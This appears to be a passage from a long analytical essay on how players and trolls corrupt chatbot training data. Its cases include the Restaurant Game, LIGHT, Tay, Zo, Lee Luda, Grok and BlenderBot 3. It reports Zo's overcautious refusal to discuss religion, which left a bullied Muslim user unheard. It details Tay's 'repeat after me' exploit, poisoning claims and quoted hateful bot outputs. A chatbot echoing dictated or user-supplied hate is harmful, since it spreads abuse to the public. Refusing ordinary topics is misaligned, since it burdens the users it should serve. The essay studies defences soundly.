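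One game the filter missed was the one where two players filled the restaurant with pie and beer. Fetching a pie, putting it on a table and going back for a beer are all ordinary actions, and a model that processes only four actions at a time cannot distinguish the fortieth pie from the first. A longer memory would not have been enough, because the software had merged pie, salmon and steak into a single food category to make patterns easier to find. The model therefore could not distinguish an order of several different dishes, which is normal, from repeated orders of the same dish.

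The filter was also bad at detecting missing events. If a customer refused service and left without ordering, the record contained a few normal actions and then stopped. The judges found this strange because they expected a meal, but the model only predicted the next step.

The filter also made the opposite error, rejecting games by people who had done nothing wrong. Some pairs served and ate dinner normally but chatted about things unrelated to restaurants, and their unfamiliar words pulled the score below the threshold. Players who made many typing mistakes, or wrote in a language other than English, would presumably have had the same problem. Removing such games makes the data cleaner by the filter's standard but less representative of the people who played. Mindpixel's filter had a similar drawback, because it lowered the standing of participants who disagreed with the majority.

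An atypical game can also be sincere. Someone who acts out a robbery with a frightened waitress may be taking the role more seriously than someone who orders a steak in silence. The judges rated only how closely a game resembled a real restaurant, so their ratings cannot show how many of the 85 atypical games that the filter removed were pranks on the researchers.

Rare behaviour can be both sensible and valuable. Waitresses hardly ever touched the decorative bowl of fruit in the kitchen, but when one picked it up, she put it on a table 63% of the time. The recordings included 37 conversations that followed, and in one the customer praised the bananas. A scriptwriter probably wouldn't have thought of this, and a rule that keeps only common actions would delete it. Orkin later gave this as a reason for relying less on statistics, since some of the most interesting things people did or said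 occurred only once in 10,000 games.

### Raids and rogue servers

A filter that learns what is normal from the players depends on most of them behaving normally, which they did not always do. At various times, large numbers of players came from the forum Something Awful and from 4chan, the message board whose users tried to poison reCAPTCHA. Orkin reports that these players were more inclined to be malicious.

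He discarded the data from periods when the overwhelming majority of visitors to the download page came from a site like 4chan. This also discards the games of anyone who played properly then. But the method does not depend on what the pranksters do, so it still works when they all play the same prank, which is when an n-gram model is weakest. It would miss a group whose members arrived a few at a time or typed the address directly.

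Discarding the recordings could not undo all the damage, because each raider had played with a partner. A newcomer who wanted to play seriously might meet a raider in the first game and never come back, and the project would lose the good games that person would have played. It had few players to spare. Of the 15,965 people who logged in before the servers closed in 2010, only 6,649 completed a game with somebody else.

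A more good-natured group came from the forum Facepunch in 2009. Its members worked out how to run their own servers, where they added guns, naked customers and a second storey. Ordinary players could join these servers by mistake, which recorded their games in Sweden instead of at MIT. One of the hackers emailed to ask for permission. The group agreed to relabel its servers so they no longer appeared in the normal list, and went on playing enthusiastically for about two weeks.

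Orkin tried to achieve the same separation without anyone's consent in Improviso, a later game about making a low-budget science-fiction film. At the end, players said whether they would play with the same partner again, and the game avoided pairing them with anyone they had rejected. The vandals would gradually be left with one another without noticing, whereas a ban might have provoked them to attack the servers. Their games might also be useful as examples of odd behaviour. The mechanism worked technically, but Improviso recorded only 877 games, too few to show whether it would have changed who played with whom.

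### Vetting the waitress one action at a time

Orkin and Roy's automated waitress followed the recording of a single game for as long as it fitted what the customer was doing, then switched to another, rather than averaging thousands of games into one way of behaving. *Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game* describes "critics", small programs that examined her next action before she carried it out. If the action was impossible, or an n-gram model rated it unlikely, the critics made her look for a different recording.

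This moved the filtering from when the training data was collected to when it was used. A game with one theft could stay in the collection, because the critics could reject the theft and still let the waitress copy how that player had served the soup.

Orkin and Roy concluded in *Automatic Learning and Generation of Social Behavior from Collective Human Gameplay* that the result preserved the "meaningful local coherence" of human interaction. Their evidence was a score based on how many three-action sequences in a game also occur in games between people. Games between an automated waitress and an automated customer averaged 0.60, while games between two people averaged 0.55. The automated pair scored higher partly because the critics allowed them less freedom.

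But the thesis also prints the automated game with the highest score, 0.85, and it makes little sense. The customer orders a salad and gets a lobster. After bringing the bill, the waitress asks the bartender for one drink after another. Each step resembles something a person did, so the critics accepted it, just as the filter had accepted the pie and beer.

The players' jokes also survived. One automated customer, when asked whether he had a reservation, replied, "I have personal reservations, but I waive them when it comes to lust". A player had presumably typed this years earlier to amuse a partner. The n-gram critic checked physical actions, so it did not reject the line.

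For the final version, Orkin hired seven people online to read 1,000 of the games and mark what was happening in them. They flagged 227 as junk, meaning the players' behaviour did not resemble what people do in a restaurant. That is a smaller share than the 39% of games the earlier judges rated atypical, probably because a game can be odd without being junk.

The readers labelled much of the misbehaviour. Their list of events included the customer stealing the register, eating the flowers or leaving without paying, and the waitress calling the police. They also marked lines as polite, rude, flirtatious or drunk. A designer could then ask for a rude waitress, and a critic would favour the lines that rude players had typed. With these labels, the software could limit insults to certain circumstances.

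The labels also let the critics take account of events further back in the game. Suppose a customer asks for a glass of water, and the waitress finds a recording in which the reply to an order was a request for identification. A reader has linked that request to an earlier order for beer. Nobody has ordered beer this time, so a critic rejects the line and the waitress tries another recording. A similar critic stopped her from serving a steak that nobody had ordered.

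People can recognise a sensible action that they have seen only once, which an n-gram model cannot, so this method is much less likely to penalise unusual but sensible play. But it is slow. The main round of marking took 415 hours, or 25 minutes per game, more than twice as long as the average game had taken to play. It cost about $3,000. Orkin then spent about two weeks sorting 18,907 different lines into groups with the same meaning.

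### LIGHT: stars for staying in character

Facebook's researchers ran a larger role-playing experiment with strangers in LIGHT, a fantasy game played entirely in text. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes how 13,188 people talked to its characters. The game gives the player a role, such as a thief, and a location, and a language model plays the other character. After each has spoken six times, the player can move on to another conversation or stop.

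The researchers retrained the model in batches and treated whatever the player said as the right response, even if the model's previous line had made no sense. Training on the model's own lines instead of the players' reduced accuracy on one test from 86% to 74%.

Every player therefore teaches the system, whether he means to or not. The players talked differently from the paid crowd workers who had written the original training conversations. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often, "kiss" six times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, and they talked less about farming. This should not count as misbehaviour, because people come to a fantasy game for daggers and quests, and a player in the role of a thief is playing his part when he threatens to steal your money.

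To encourage good acting, the game awarded one to four stars for each line. A model ranked the player's line among many lines from the training data by how well it suited the character and the conversation so far. A line earned two stars for ranking in the top 2,000, three for the top 1,000, and four for the top 100. The stars counted towards a public leaderboard and badges for the characters the player had portrayed.

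Like the Restaurant Game's filter, the acting score measures how expected a contribution is, but LIGHT's players could see their scores. This could lead a bored player to play better, which a filter applied afterwards can't do. Players could also learn to say what the model already predicted, much as the ESP Game had rewarded "tree" over "oak". A player with an original idea of how a thief should talk might get one star, and anyone who cared about the leaderboard would learn to use stock phrases.

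### Why LIGHT's characters could not repeat an insult

Two other defences dealt with offensive language. A safety classifier, a program trained to recognise it, checked messages from both the player and the model. The deployed models chose each reply from a fixed list rather than composing their own. The researchers had vetted these replies beforehand, as well as the descriptions of all the places and characters.

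The fixed list protects better than the classifier against characters repeating insults, because it works even when an insult goes unrecognised. If a thousand players had typed the same new slur and the classifier had missed it every time, the characters still could not have said it. Players could at most have taught the model to choose a harmless sentence where it would seem cruel, such as by answering "I am dying" with a cheerful line about the weather. Cobot's nine actions had given it similar protection.

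A fixed list also limits what a character can talk about. Shuster and colleagues did use the players' conversations to train models that write their own replies, but they tested these models only offline, where no player would see the output. They do not report how many messages the safety classifier stopped or missed, so its contribution is hard to judge.

### Three rounds, and whether dropping weak play helped

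The first models in the game had learned only from the paid workers. The second round added 50,982 examples from players, and the third added another 180,010. The researchers measured progress by giving each model 20 possible replies and counting how often it picked the one a person had really given.

| Training data | Test on players' conversations | Test on paid workers' conversations | Same, in places new to the model |
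|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: paid workers only | 81.6% | 87.1% | 82.4% |
| Round 2: first batch from players added | 84.6% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Round 3: second batch added | 87.6% | 87.7% | 83.5% |

Accuracy on the players' conversations rose by three points in each round. On the paid workers' conversations it rose by about one point or less over both rounds, so most of the gain came from learning how players in particular talk. Still, the scores on the workers' conversations didn't fall, which is reassuring because they might have if the players had mostly typed nonsense.

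The researchers also compared models on live players by assigning the models at random and recording how often players went on to another conversation. Adding the players' data raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of 0.7. The effect is modest, but it reflects what people chose to do with their own time. The rate is an imperfect measure of good behaviour, though, because someone who enjoys baiting the characters will also want another conversation.

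Shuster and colleagues then used the acting score as a filter. In one experiment, they added 10,000 examples from a single score level to the paid workers' data, and repeated this for each level. The higher the score, the more accurate the resulting model. This seems to show that weak conversations should go. But when they took the full collection and removed the weak ones, accuracy went down:

| Conversations removed | Accuracy on players' conversations |
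|---|---|
| None | 87.06% |
| Those with fewer than 6 stars in total | 86.69% |
| Those with fewer than 9 stars in total | 85.38% |

The two findings are compatible. The model learned less from an example in a weak conversation than from one in a strong conversation, but it still learned something, and the removed examples were not replaced with better ones. A player who answers the king with "ok" is a dull actor, but people do sometimes answer that way. The loss from the milder cut is tiny, about 11 of the 2,968 test replies, and may be chance. The loss from the stricter cut was about 50 replies.

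The test contained only complete conversations with at least nine stars. This should have favoured the stricter filter, which left training data of the same kind, so its failure to improve the model's predictions is all the more striking. But a test without weak conversations would hardly reveal whether a model had learned to answer rude players rudely, so filtering by score may still have improved the model's behaviour.

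A low score also does not identify a troll. The player could have been hostile, bored, unfamiliar with English or inventive, and the filter did not distinguish between these cases. Facebook's parent company returned to this problem with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot.

### A dragon whose trainers compete

Another way to deal with bad teachers is to make them lose out when they teach badly. Three years before the LIGHT paper, Facebook researchers tried this on paid workers with a method they called Mechanical Turker Descent, after the job site Mechanical Turk. In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) asked each worker to train a dragon to follow orders in a text adventure. A worker might carry out the actions "get armor" and "wear armor", then type a sentence that should make a dragon do the same, such as "pick up the armor and put it on".

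In each round, 30 workers had up to 40 minutes to write at least ten such examples. The system then trained a separate dragon for each worker on that worker's examples plus a shared collection from earlier rounds. It tested each dragon on the other 29 workers' examples and on a shared test set. The workers with the best dragons got a bonus. The system added everyone's examples to the shared collection before the next round.

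If *A*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy of worker *i*'s dragon on worker *j*'s examples, and *B*ᵢ its accuracy on the shared test set, worker *i*'s score is

*S*ᵢ = (*m* × Σ *A*ᵢⱼ + *T* × *B*ᵢ) / ((*N* − 1) × *m* + *T*)

The sum runs over all the other workers, *N* is the number of workers, *T* is the size of the shared test set, and *m* is the size of the smallest set of examples any worker wrote. Using *m* for everybody means a worker who writes 100 examples has no more influence on a rival's score than one who writes ten.

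Suppose a worker tries to hurt his rivals by writing ten nonsense commands. With 30 workers, a minimum of ten examples each and a shared test set of 200, his commands make up 10/490, or 2%, of the examples each rival is scored on. A rival whose dragon would otherwise have followed 40% of the saboteur's commands loses 0.8 of a percentage point. The saboteur's own dragon learns from the nonsense, while the other 29 learn something useful. Two colluders who agreed that "take" means "drop" would do well on each other's examples and badly on everyone else's. The system also grouped workers at random and gave them no way to communicate.

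The method also discourages examples that are correct but useless. An easy command teaches a worker's own dragon nothing new and gives points to all the rivals' dragons. Workers who earned a fixed sum per example had no reason to avoid easy commands, and this showed in the results. A model trained on their data managed 66% of commands that needed one action, against 64% for the competitive method, but only 9% of those that needed four, against 23%.

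Competition produced a model that followed 41.8% of the test commands, compared with 33.4% for ordinary collection at the same total pay. Part of the gain came from telling workers immediately whether the current dragon already understood a command, and part from letting them write more than ten. Without either feature, accuracy was still 38.6%, so the contest itself probably accounts for much of the improvement. The test somewhat favoured the competitive method, because many of the commands came from competing workers. On commands from the ordinary collection, a competitive version limited to ten examples led by only 47.8% to 46.1%.

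These results show that competition made honest workers write better examples. Yang and colleagues also claimed that competition resists cheating, but they argued this from the scoring rule and did not test it by staging an attack. Their argument is convincing for workers who want the bonus. It probably weakens as the shared collection grows, because ten bad examples among thousands of good ones will hardly affect the dragon of the worker who wrote them.

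The bonus would not deter a worker who was willing to come last. The score decided who received it, but the examples of all 30 workers went into the shared collection, including those of the worker whose dragon scored lowest. A prankster who taught his dragon to eat the furniture would miss the bonus, but every dragon in the next round would still learn from his examples.

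## Microsoft's Tay and what its users taught it

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, would post whatever a user dictated, whereas LIGHT's characters could say only lines that researchers had vetted. Within a day Tay had posted that feminism was a cancer and that Hitler was right, and Microsoft had taken it offline. Most of the worst posts probably came from users who told Tay what to say, though some of the evidence fits the usual story that trolls retrained a friendly program to talk like a Nazi.

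### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a teenage girl and to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company built it from public data, with some help from improvisational comedians. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would also record its conversations to adapt its speech to each person. One of the developers told BuzzFeed, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets" (quoted in Jesse Walker, 2016). The developer did not say whether this meant a separate memory for each user, like Cobot's, or a shared model that learns from everybody.

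The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay signed off just after midnight, after posting more than 96,000 tweets. It had been online for about 16 hours, so it must have started at around eight in the morning on the US East Coast and averaged about 100 tweets a minute.

Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by the doctoral student Russell Thomas, reconstructs the attack from threads on /pol/, a board on 4chan. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours, the board's users sent Tay insults and provocations with no apparent plan, and Thomas found no sign that this changed Tay. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would obey the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/ with a working example.

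Thomas doesn't give a time zone. If the forum's clock showed Eastern time, the board had the trick for the last seven hours of Tay's run. If it showed Pacific time, which Thomas uses for most of his own updates, the board had it for about four hours.

By 6:50 the next morning, Microsoft was deleting the worst tweets. It first said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a later statement, quoted by Public Radio Tulsa (2016), it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and said the company would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. According to Know Your Meme, Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of which read "You are too fast, please take a rest", before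 Microsoft switched it off again.

### "Repeat after me"

Users could make Tay repeat their words by sending two messages. A user first sent "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, and it then posted the user's next message as its own. The user could take a screenshot of that last post alone, and anybody who saw the picture would think Tay had come up with the remark.

In *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the offensive ones. He published no count and only a small sample, which he calls non-random. The Verge also searched the tweets and attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying. It is safe to say that dictation produced a large share of the offensive posts, but neither source shows how large.

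Thomas first wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system, where it could reuse them with other people. He withdrew this claim later the same day because he had searched for examples of reuse and found none. That is meaningful evidence against the usual story, since he was looking for support for his own claim. But his search was incomplete, because Microsoft had already deleted many tweets and he could not see Tay's private conversations on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe.

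Thomas suspected that the command was left over from older software. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he points to ALICE, a free chatbot whose rules include responses to "repeat after me" and "repeat this". When he tried ALICE, it answered "repeat after me" with three dots and obeyed only "repeat this". This shows that chatbot authors had written such rules before, but it's weak evidence that Microsoft used ALICE's.

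### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay also made some offensive remarks that nobody had told it to repeat. In a thread that Thomas found in Google's cache, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, it replied with a line about Swift and rape. When people tweeted only the name "Bruce Jenner", Tay sometimes praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero and sometimes denied that she was a real woman.

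Tay could have taken such replies from the data Microsoft used before the launch, the current conversation, its record of that user, or what other people had told it since the morning. Only the last would mean that trolls had retrained it for everybody.

The reply denying that Jenner was a woman also complained that she had won "woman of the year", an award from 2015. Somebody could easily have tweeted that sentence months before Tay went online. Tay's inconsistency also suggests that it was reusing what people had written. Its tweets called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also included "i love feminism now". A program that picks or recombines people's remarks on a topic would produce both kinds, even if no troll had influenced it. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* also explains a reply about the Holocaust as word association, but it leaves open whether the associations came from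 the original data or from later users.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Tay's Trespasses* (2025), a university teaching case, describes a more likely example of learning. A user tweeted that Jews "prolly did 9/11", and Tay soon tweeted "Jews did 9/11". The similarity suggests learning, but the case doesn't say whether Tay was answering the same person or whether somebody else had dictated the sentence in the meantime.

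For comparison, Thomas quotes a developer whose own small chatbot did learn from a troll. It "went casually racist" within a day or two, and the developer used the logs to trace the change to one vitriolic user. He left it running to see whether other conversations would dilute the effect. After a few months it was much less racist but still occasionally made racist remarks. He could identify this as learning because he had the logs and the behaviour lasted for months.

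Only Microsoft could have checked this for Tay, by asking both the launch-morning version and the midnight version the same questions. It released no such comparison.

Even so, security specialists adopted the story that users had retrained Tay. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks that the company had compiled with the research organisation MITRE and others. The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* calls the episode "Tay Poisoning" and says that users poisoned the training data. A later version, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, adds that they did so through "repeat after me" and that Tay then repeated the language to innocent users unprompted.

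These entries are not much better evidence of poisoning than the news reports were. They might draw on inside knowledge, since Microsoft had a part in the catalogue, but the case studies page cites only Lee's apology and a magazine article. Lee wrote that users had exploited a vulnerability, which could mean either a weakness in how Tay learned or the repeat command.

### What Microsoft tested and what it missed

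Lee's apology said that Microsoft had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. One visible filter was a rule that overrode Tay's normal replies on Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

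He did not identify the attack. The repeat command is the obvious candidate, since a trick that spreads through a forum fits his phrase "a coordinated attack" better than six hours of random insults do. But the company had at first blamed learning. Microsoft also did not say how Tay learned, whether or how often its shared model changed during those 16 hours, or how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive.

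Thomas blamed poor quality control. If a developer had added the repeat command for testing, somebody should have noticed and removed it before the launch. Filtering every outgoing tweet would also have helped, whether Tay had learned the words or was only repeating them. The AI specialist Azeem Azhar suggested that Tay should have refused to discuss words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide". This would have stopped some of the posts, but the sentence about Jews and 9/11 contains only words that people also use innocently.

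### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that developers of learning software owe the public more care than other developers do. Ordinary software stays the same after release, so somebody can usually trace an error to the code. Software that changes in response to its users may behave in ways that its developers can't predict or quickly repair. In the paper's words, "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", because developers know about this risk in advance and should expect surprises.

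The paper proposes four duties. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, ideally with volunteers. Governments should require independent review, similar to the board approval required for university research on people. Developers should be open about what they do not know, and they should test for longer and add more safeguards than they would for ordinary software.

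The paper assumes that Tay's learning caused the trouble. If users dictated most of the offensive posts, the opacity of neural networks had little to do with them, because a repeat command is a fixed rule that a tester can find by typing three words. This weakens the paper's use of Tay as an example of unpredictable learning. If anything, it makes Microsoft more responsible, since the fault was easier to find.

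Miller and colleagues also claim that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive posts from the public. That would have required someone to approve each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, Microsoft would have needed eight or nine people reading without a break, and more at busy times. It could have afforded this for a day, and it could also have admitted fewer users.

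In Microsoft's defence, a company can prepare for abuse in general and still fail to foresee a particular trick. Its earlier chatbot Xiaoice had talked with 15 million people in China, which may have made the risk look small. Lee still took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". The computer scientist Bryson (2016) praised the company for this in *Bot authoring is not tool building*.

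Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. The same question arises in American negligence law. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, expects developers to argue, unsuccessfully, that nobody could have anticipated exactly how their software would react to misuse. In one case Kowert cites, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, badly burning a worker. The court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have guarded against such an accident, because the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated". *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, likewise argues that a novel path to harm should not excuse developers. Both works concern physical injury, so they apply to offensive tweets only by analogy.

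An attack of this general kind was easy to foresee. Years earlier, the researcher Antonella De Angeli had found that 11% of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky were pornographic, although it was programmed to avoid sexual terms, as Times Higher Education reported. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, studied sexual talk and verbal abuse directed at chatbots. In 2009, 4chan users organised to feed obscene answers to reCAPTCHA.

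Microsoft itself had shut down a Santa Claus chatbot for children in December 2007, after a reader of a technology news site reported an obscene chat, according to Mintz (2007) in *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa*. Santa had not learned the language from users. CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List* quotes a Microsoft statement saying that the company had removed the language from the program's script. But the episode had shown Microsoft how quickly one bad conversation could become news.

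Even the specific trick had a precedent. A reader of Thomas's blog recalled using similar commands in the late 1990s to make bots flood chatrooms with text, which got him banned from many of them. Microsoft's testers may not have known this history, but they could have learned it by asking people who had run public chatbots.

### Zo and the cost of blocked topics

Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016, and at first offered it only on the messaging app Kik. That alone removed much of the appeal for pranksters, because a reply in a private chat doesn't reach an audience unless somebody publishes it. Zo later appeared on other services, including Twitter.

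Microsoft also made Zo avoid politics and religion. A reporter who talked to it for over a year describes the results in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she added that it was for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a message about a song at her bar mitzvah, but gave a friendly answer to one about going to church on Sunday. If she persisted with a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation.

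This was a per-example filter that reacted to words regardless of the rest of the message. Trolls could presumably find other words, but a Muslim or Jewish teenager had no other word for her identity. The examples come from one reporter's chats, so they don't show how often ordinary users ran into the filter, but they do show that it burdened some users more than others, including some of the people Tay's attackers had insulted. Microsoft relaxed the response to a few terms after Quartz asked about them.

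The blocking didn't fully work either. Entrepreneur reported that BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent". Microsoft said it had corrected the error. A filter on users' messages cannot stop a model from bringing up a forbidden subject unprompted, so the replies need checking too.

Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, instead restricted what its bots could learn from users. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that the bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they retained for use with everyone. She said trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt the company's best-known bot, Mitsuku, and failed. Kunze was promoting her own product, and no outsider seems to have tested the claim. But the method is sound as long as the supervisors can keep up, and it would have let a Muslim user mention her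 religion.

### Lee Luda: private chats as training data

A chatbot can give offensive replies without being attacked. The start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. About 750,000 people used it within three weeks. It made hostile remarks about lesbians, disabled people and others, and Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

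Some users tried to draw Luda into sexual conversations and shared their methods online. But its language came mainly from earlier private messages, which Scatter Lab had used to train it. People had uploaded them to another of the company's apps, Science of Love, which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without proper consent, and fined it 103.3 million won (about $92,000).

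According to the commission, Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written. Scatter Lab could hardly have vetted them all, as LIGHT's researchers did with their list, because reading them at one per second would take almost 28,000 hours. The women were talking to partners and friends, not playing pranks or trying to sabotage a chatbot, and had no reason to write as though a machine would repeat their words to strangers. Banning trolls or limiting learning from live users would not have kept their prejudices out.

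### Grok: instructions that made users' posts contagious

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on 8 July 2025. The incident resembled Tay's, but the explanation xAI posted on 12 July gives a different cause. Late on 7 July, the company had updated the software that prepares posts for the language model. The update brought back obsolete instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok's replies on X.

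xAI says it experimented with the instructions to find which ones were responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and a third to answer like a human and be engaging. Together, by the company's account, these led Grok to echo and reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed in the same thread.

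So users supplied much of the extremist material, while xAI's own instructions told Grok to match it. Those instructions applied to every thread, even when nobody was trying to manipulate Grok, whereas Tay's attackers had to type "repeat after me" each time. xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, which means that the posts had not retrained it. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, but the repair is consistent with it. xAI removed the obsolete code and rewrote the instructions, and did not report having to train a new model.

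## BlenderBot 3: telling helpful users from trolls

On 5 August 2022, six years after Tay, Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Meta wanted to train later versions on what strangers said to the chatbot. Its researchers expected careless or malicious users, whom they called trolls, and had been testing filters to separate them from helpful users. The best filter worked well against most simulated trolls, but every filter that removed data made things worse against one kind of troll.

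### Feedback buttons and batch retraining

BlenderBot 3 was a 175-billion-parameter language model that could search the internet. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each of its messages. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as off topic, nonsensical or inappropriate. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

During a chat, the bot stored notes about the user, such as "I have a black cat", and could use them later in the conversation. The shared model did not change while people were talking to it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that they would train it in "successive large batches". They add that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations before studying how the training affected its safety.

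A safety classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's messages and the bot's planned replies, and the bot changed the subject if either check found a problem. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users also had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. This agreement probably deterred few people who already intended to do so.

Some offensive replies got through anyway and caused controversy in the first weekend. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, called the replies "painful" but argued that public demonstrations were needed to build robust systems (Fortune, 2022).

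### Who came to talk

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. They report that about 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations.

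That figure depends heavily on the cut-off, which the researchers themselves call "relatively arbitrary". An average conversation had 23 messages, so two flagged messages were enough to make it adversarial. Their data also count conversations, not people, and 26% of the conversations crossed the line. With lower cut-offs, the share rises to nearly half:

| Flagged messages needed | Adversarial share of conversations | Good human messages, standard | Good human messages, adversarial |
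|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 26% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| More than 2% | 42% | 79.6% | 52.5% |
| More than 1% | 47% | 80.7% | 55.2% |

The last two columns come from paid crowdworkers. Three of them judged each message in a sample of about 13,000, and the majority rating was used. With the 5% cut-off, they rated 23% of the human messages in adversarial conversations as inappropriate, compared with 5% in standard ones. The bot's behavior varied less between the two kinds of conversation than its users' did. Crowdworkers rated 85.5% of its messages as good in standard conversations and 77.2% in adversarial ones.

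How people hear about a chatbot affects how they treat it. The few users Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch had far fewer adversarial conversations. After the news coverage, many visitors wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. Xu and colleagues think the website's design matters too, since most players of LIGHT, who had a character to play and a score to earn, behaved well. Another chatbot might therefore attract a much smaller or larger share of trolls.

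### When users and paid judges disagree

Crowdworkers also judged bot messages that users had already rated, without any special attention to what the user had clicked:

| The user's feedback | Bot messages that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 70.5% |

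Users' clicks were informative, since crowdworkers liked the messages users had approved more often than the rest and the rejected ones much less often. But the crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. Users also left most inappropriate messages unflagged. They flagged 0.1% of all bot messages as inappropriate, while the crowdworkers' sample suggests that about 1.1% were.

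Trolls probably explain only a small part of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers rated as good 50% of the messages that users flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations, and 44% of those flagged in standard ones. Someone who insults a chatbot may still use its feedback buttons honestly. Most of the disputed flags presumably came from mistakes, differences in taste, or users who knew something about the conversation that the crowdworkers did not.

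Measured agreement between crowdworkers and users also depends on how researchers count votes. In an earlier, smaller sample, Shuster and colleagues treated a message as bad if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. By that rule, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' thumbs-downs.

Outside judges can also be wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise replies with and without the user's feedback. The feedback helped the models fix the problems users had pointed out, but other language models acting as judges often preferred the unfixed version. The result applies to paid human judges only by analogy. Still, an operator who discards every click that an outsider disputes will lose some of the most useful ones.

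### SafetyMix: half helpers, half trolls

Real feedback does not come with a record of who was lying, so Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, the experiment in which simulated bad users raised a classifier's error rate from 4% to 31%. They took messages that crowdworkers had written and correctly labelled as safe or unsafe, divided them among simulated users, and corrupted some users' labels.

| Simulated user | Messages | Labels |
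|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Hard to classify | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | All "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | All "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Only disguised abuse | All "safe" |

Earlier researchers had collected the hard messages by asking crowdworkers to fool a classifier, for example by being abusive without swearing. In each experiment with trolls, helpers supplied half the data and one type of troll supplied the other half.

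The training set had only 200 messages, about ten from each of about 20 users. Ju and colleagues kept it small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They started with a language model of 128 million parameters, which is tiny by later standards, and trained it to classify the messages.

They then tested the classifier on 1,000 ordinary, correctly labelled messages, of which 900 were safe and 100 unsafe. The overall error rate is the average of the error rates for the two groups. For example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of the safe messages and missed 20% of the unsafe ones would have an overall error rate of 12%. One that labelled every message safe would have an overall error rate of 50%, even though it would label 900 of the 1,000 correctly.

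### How the filters treat ten labels

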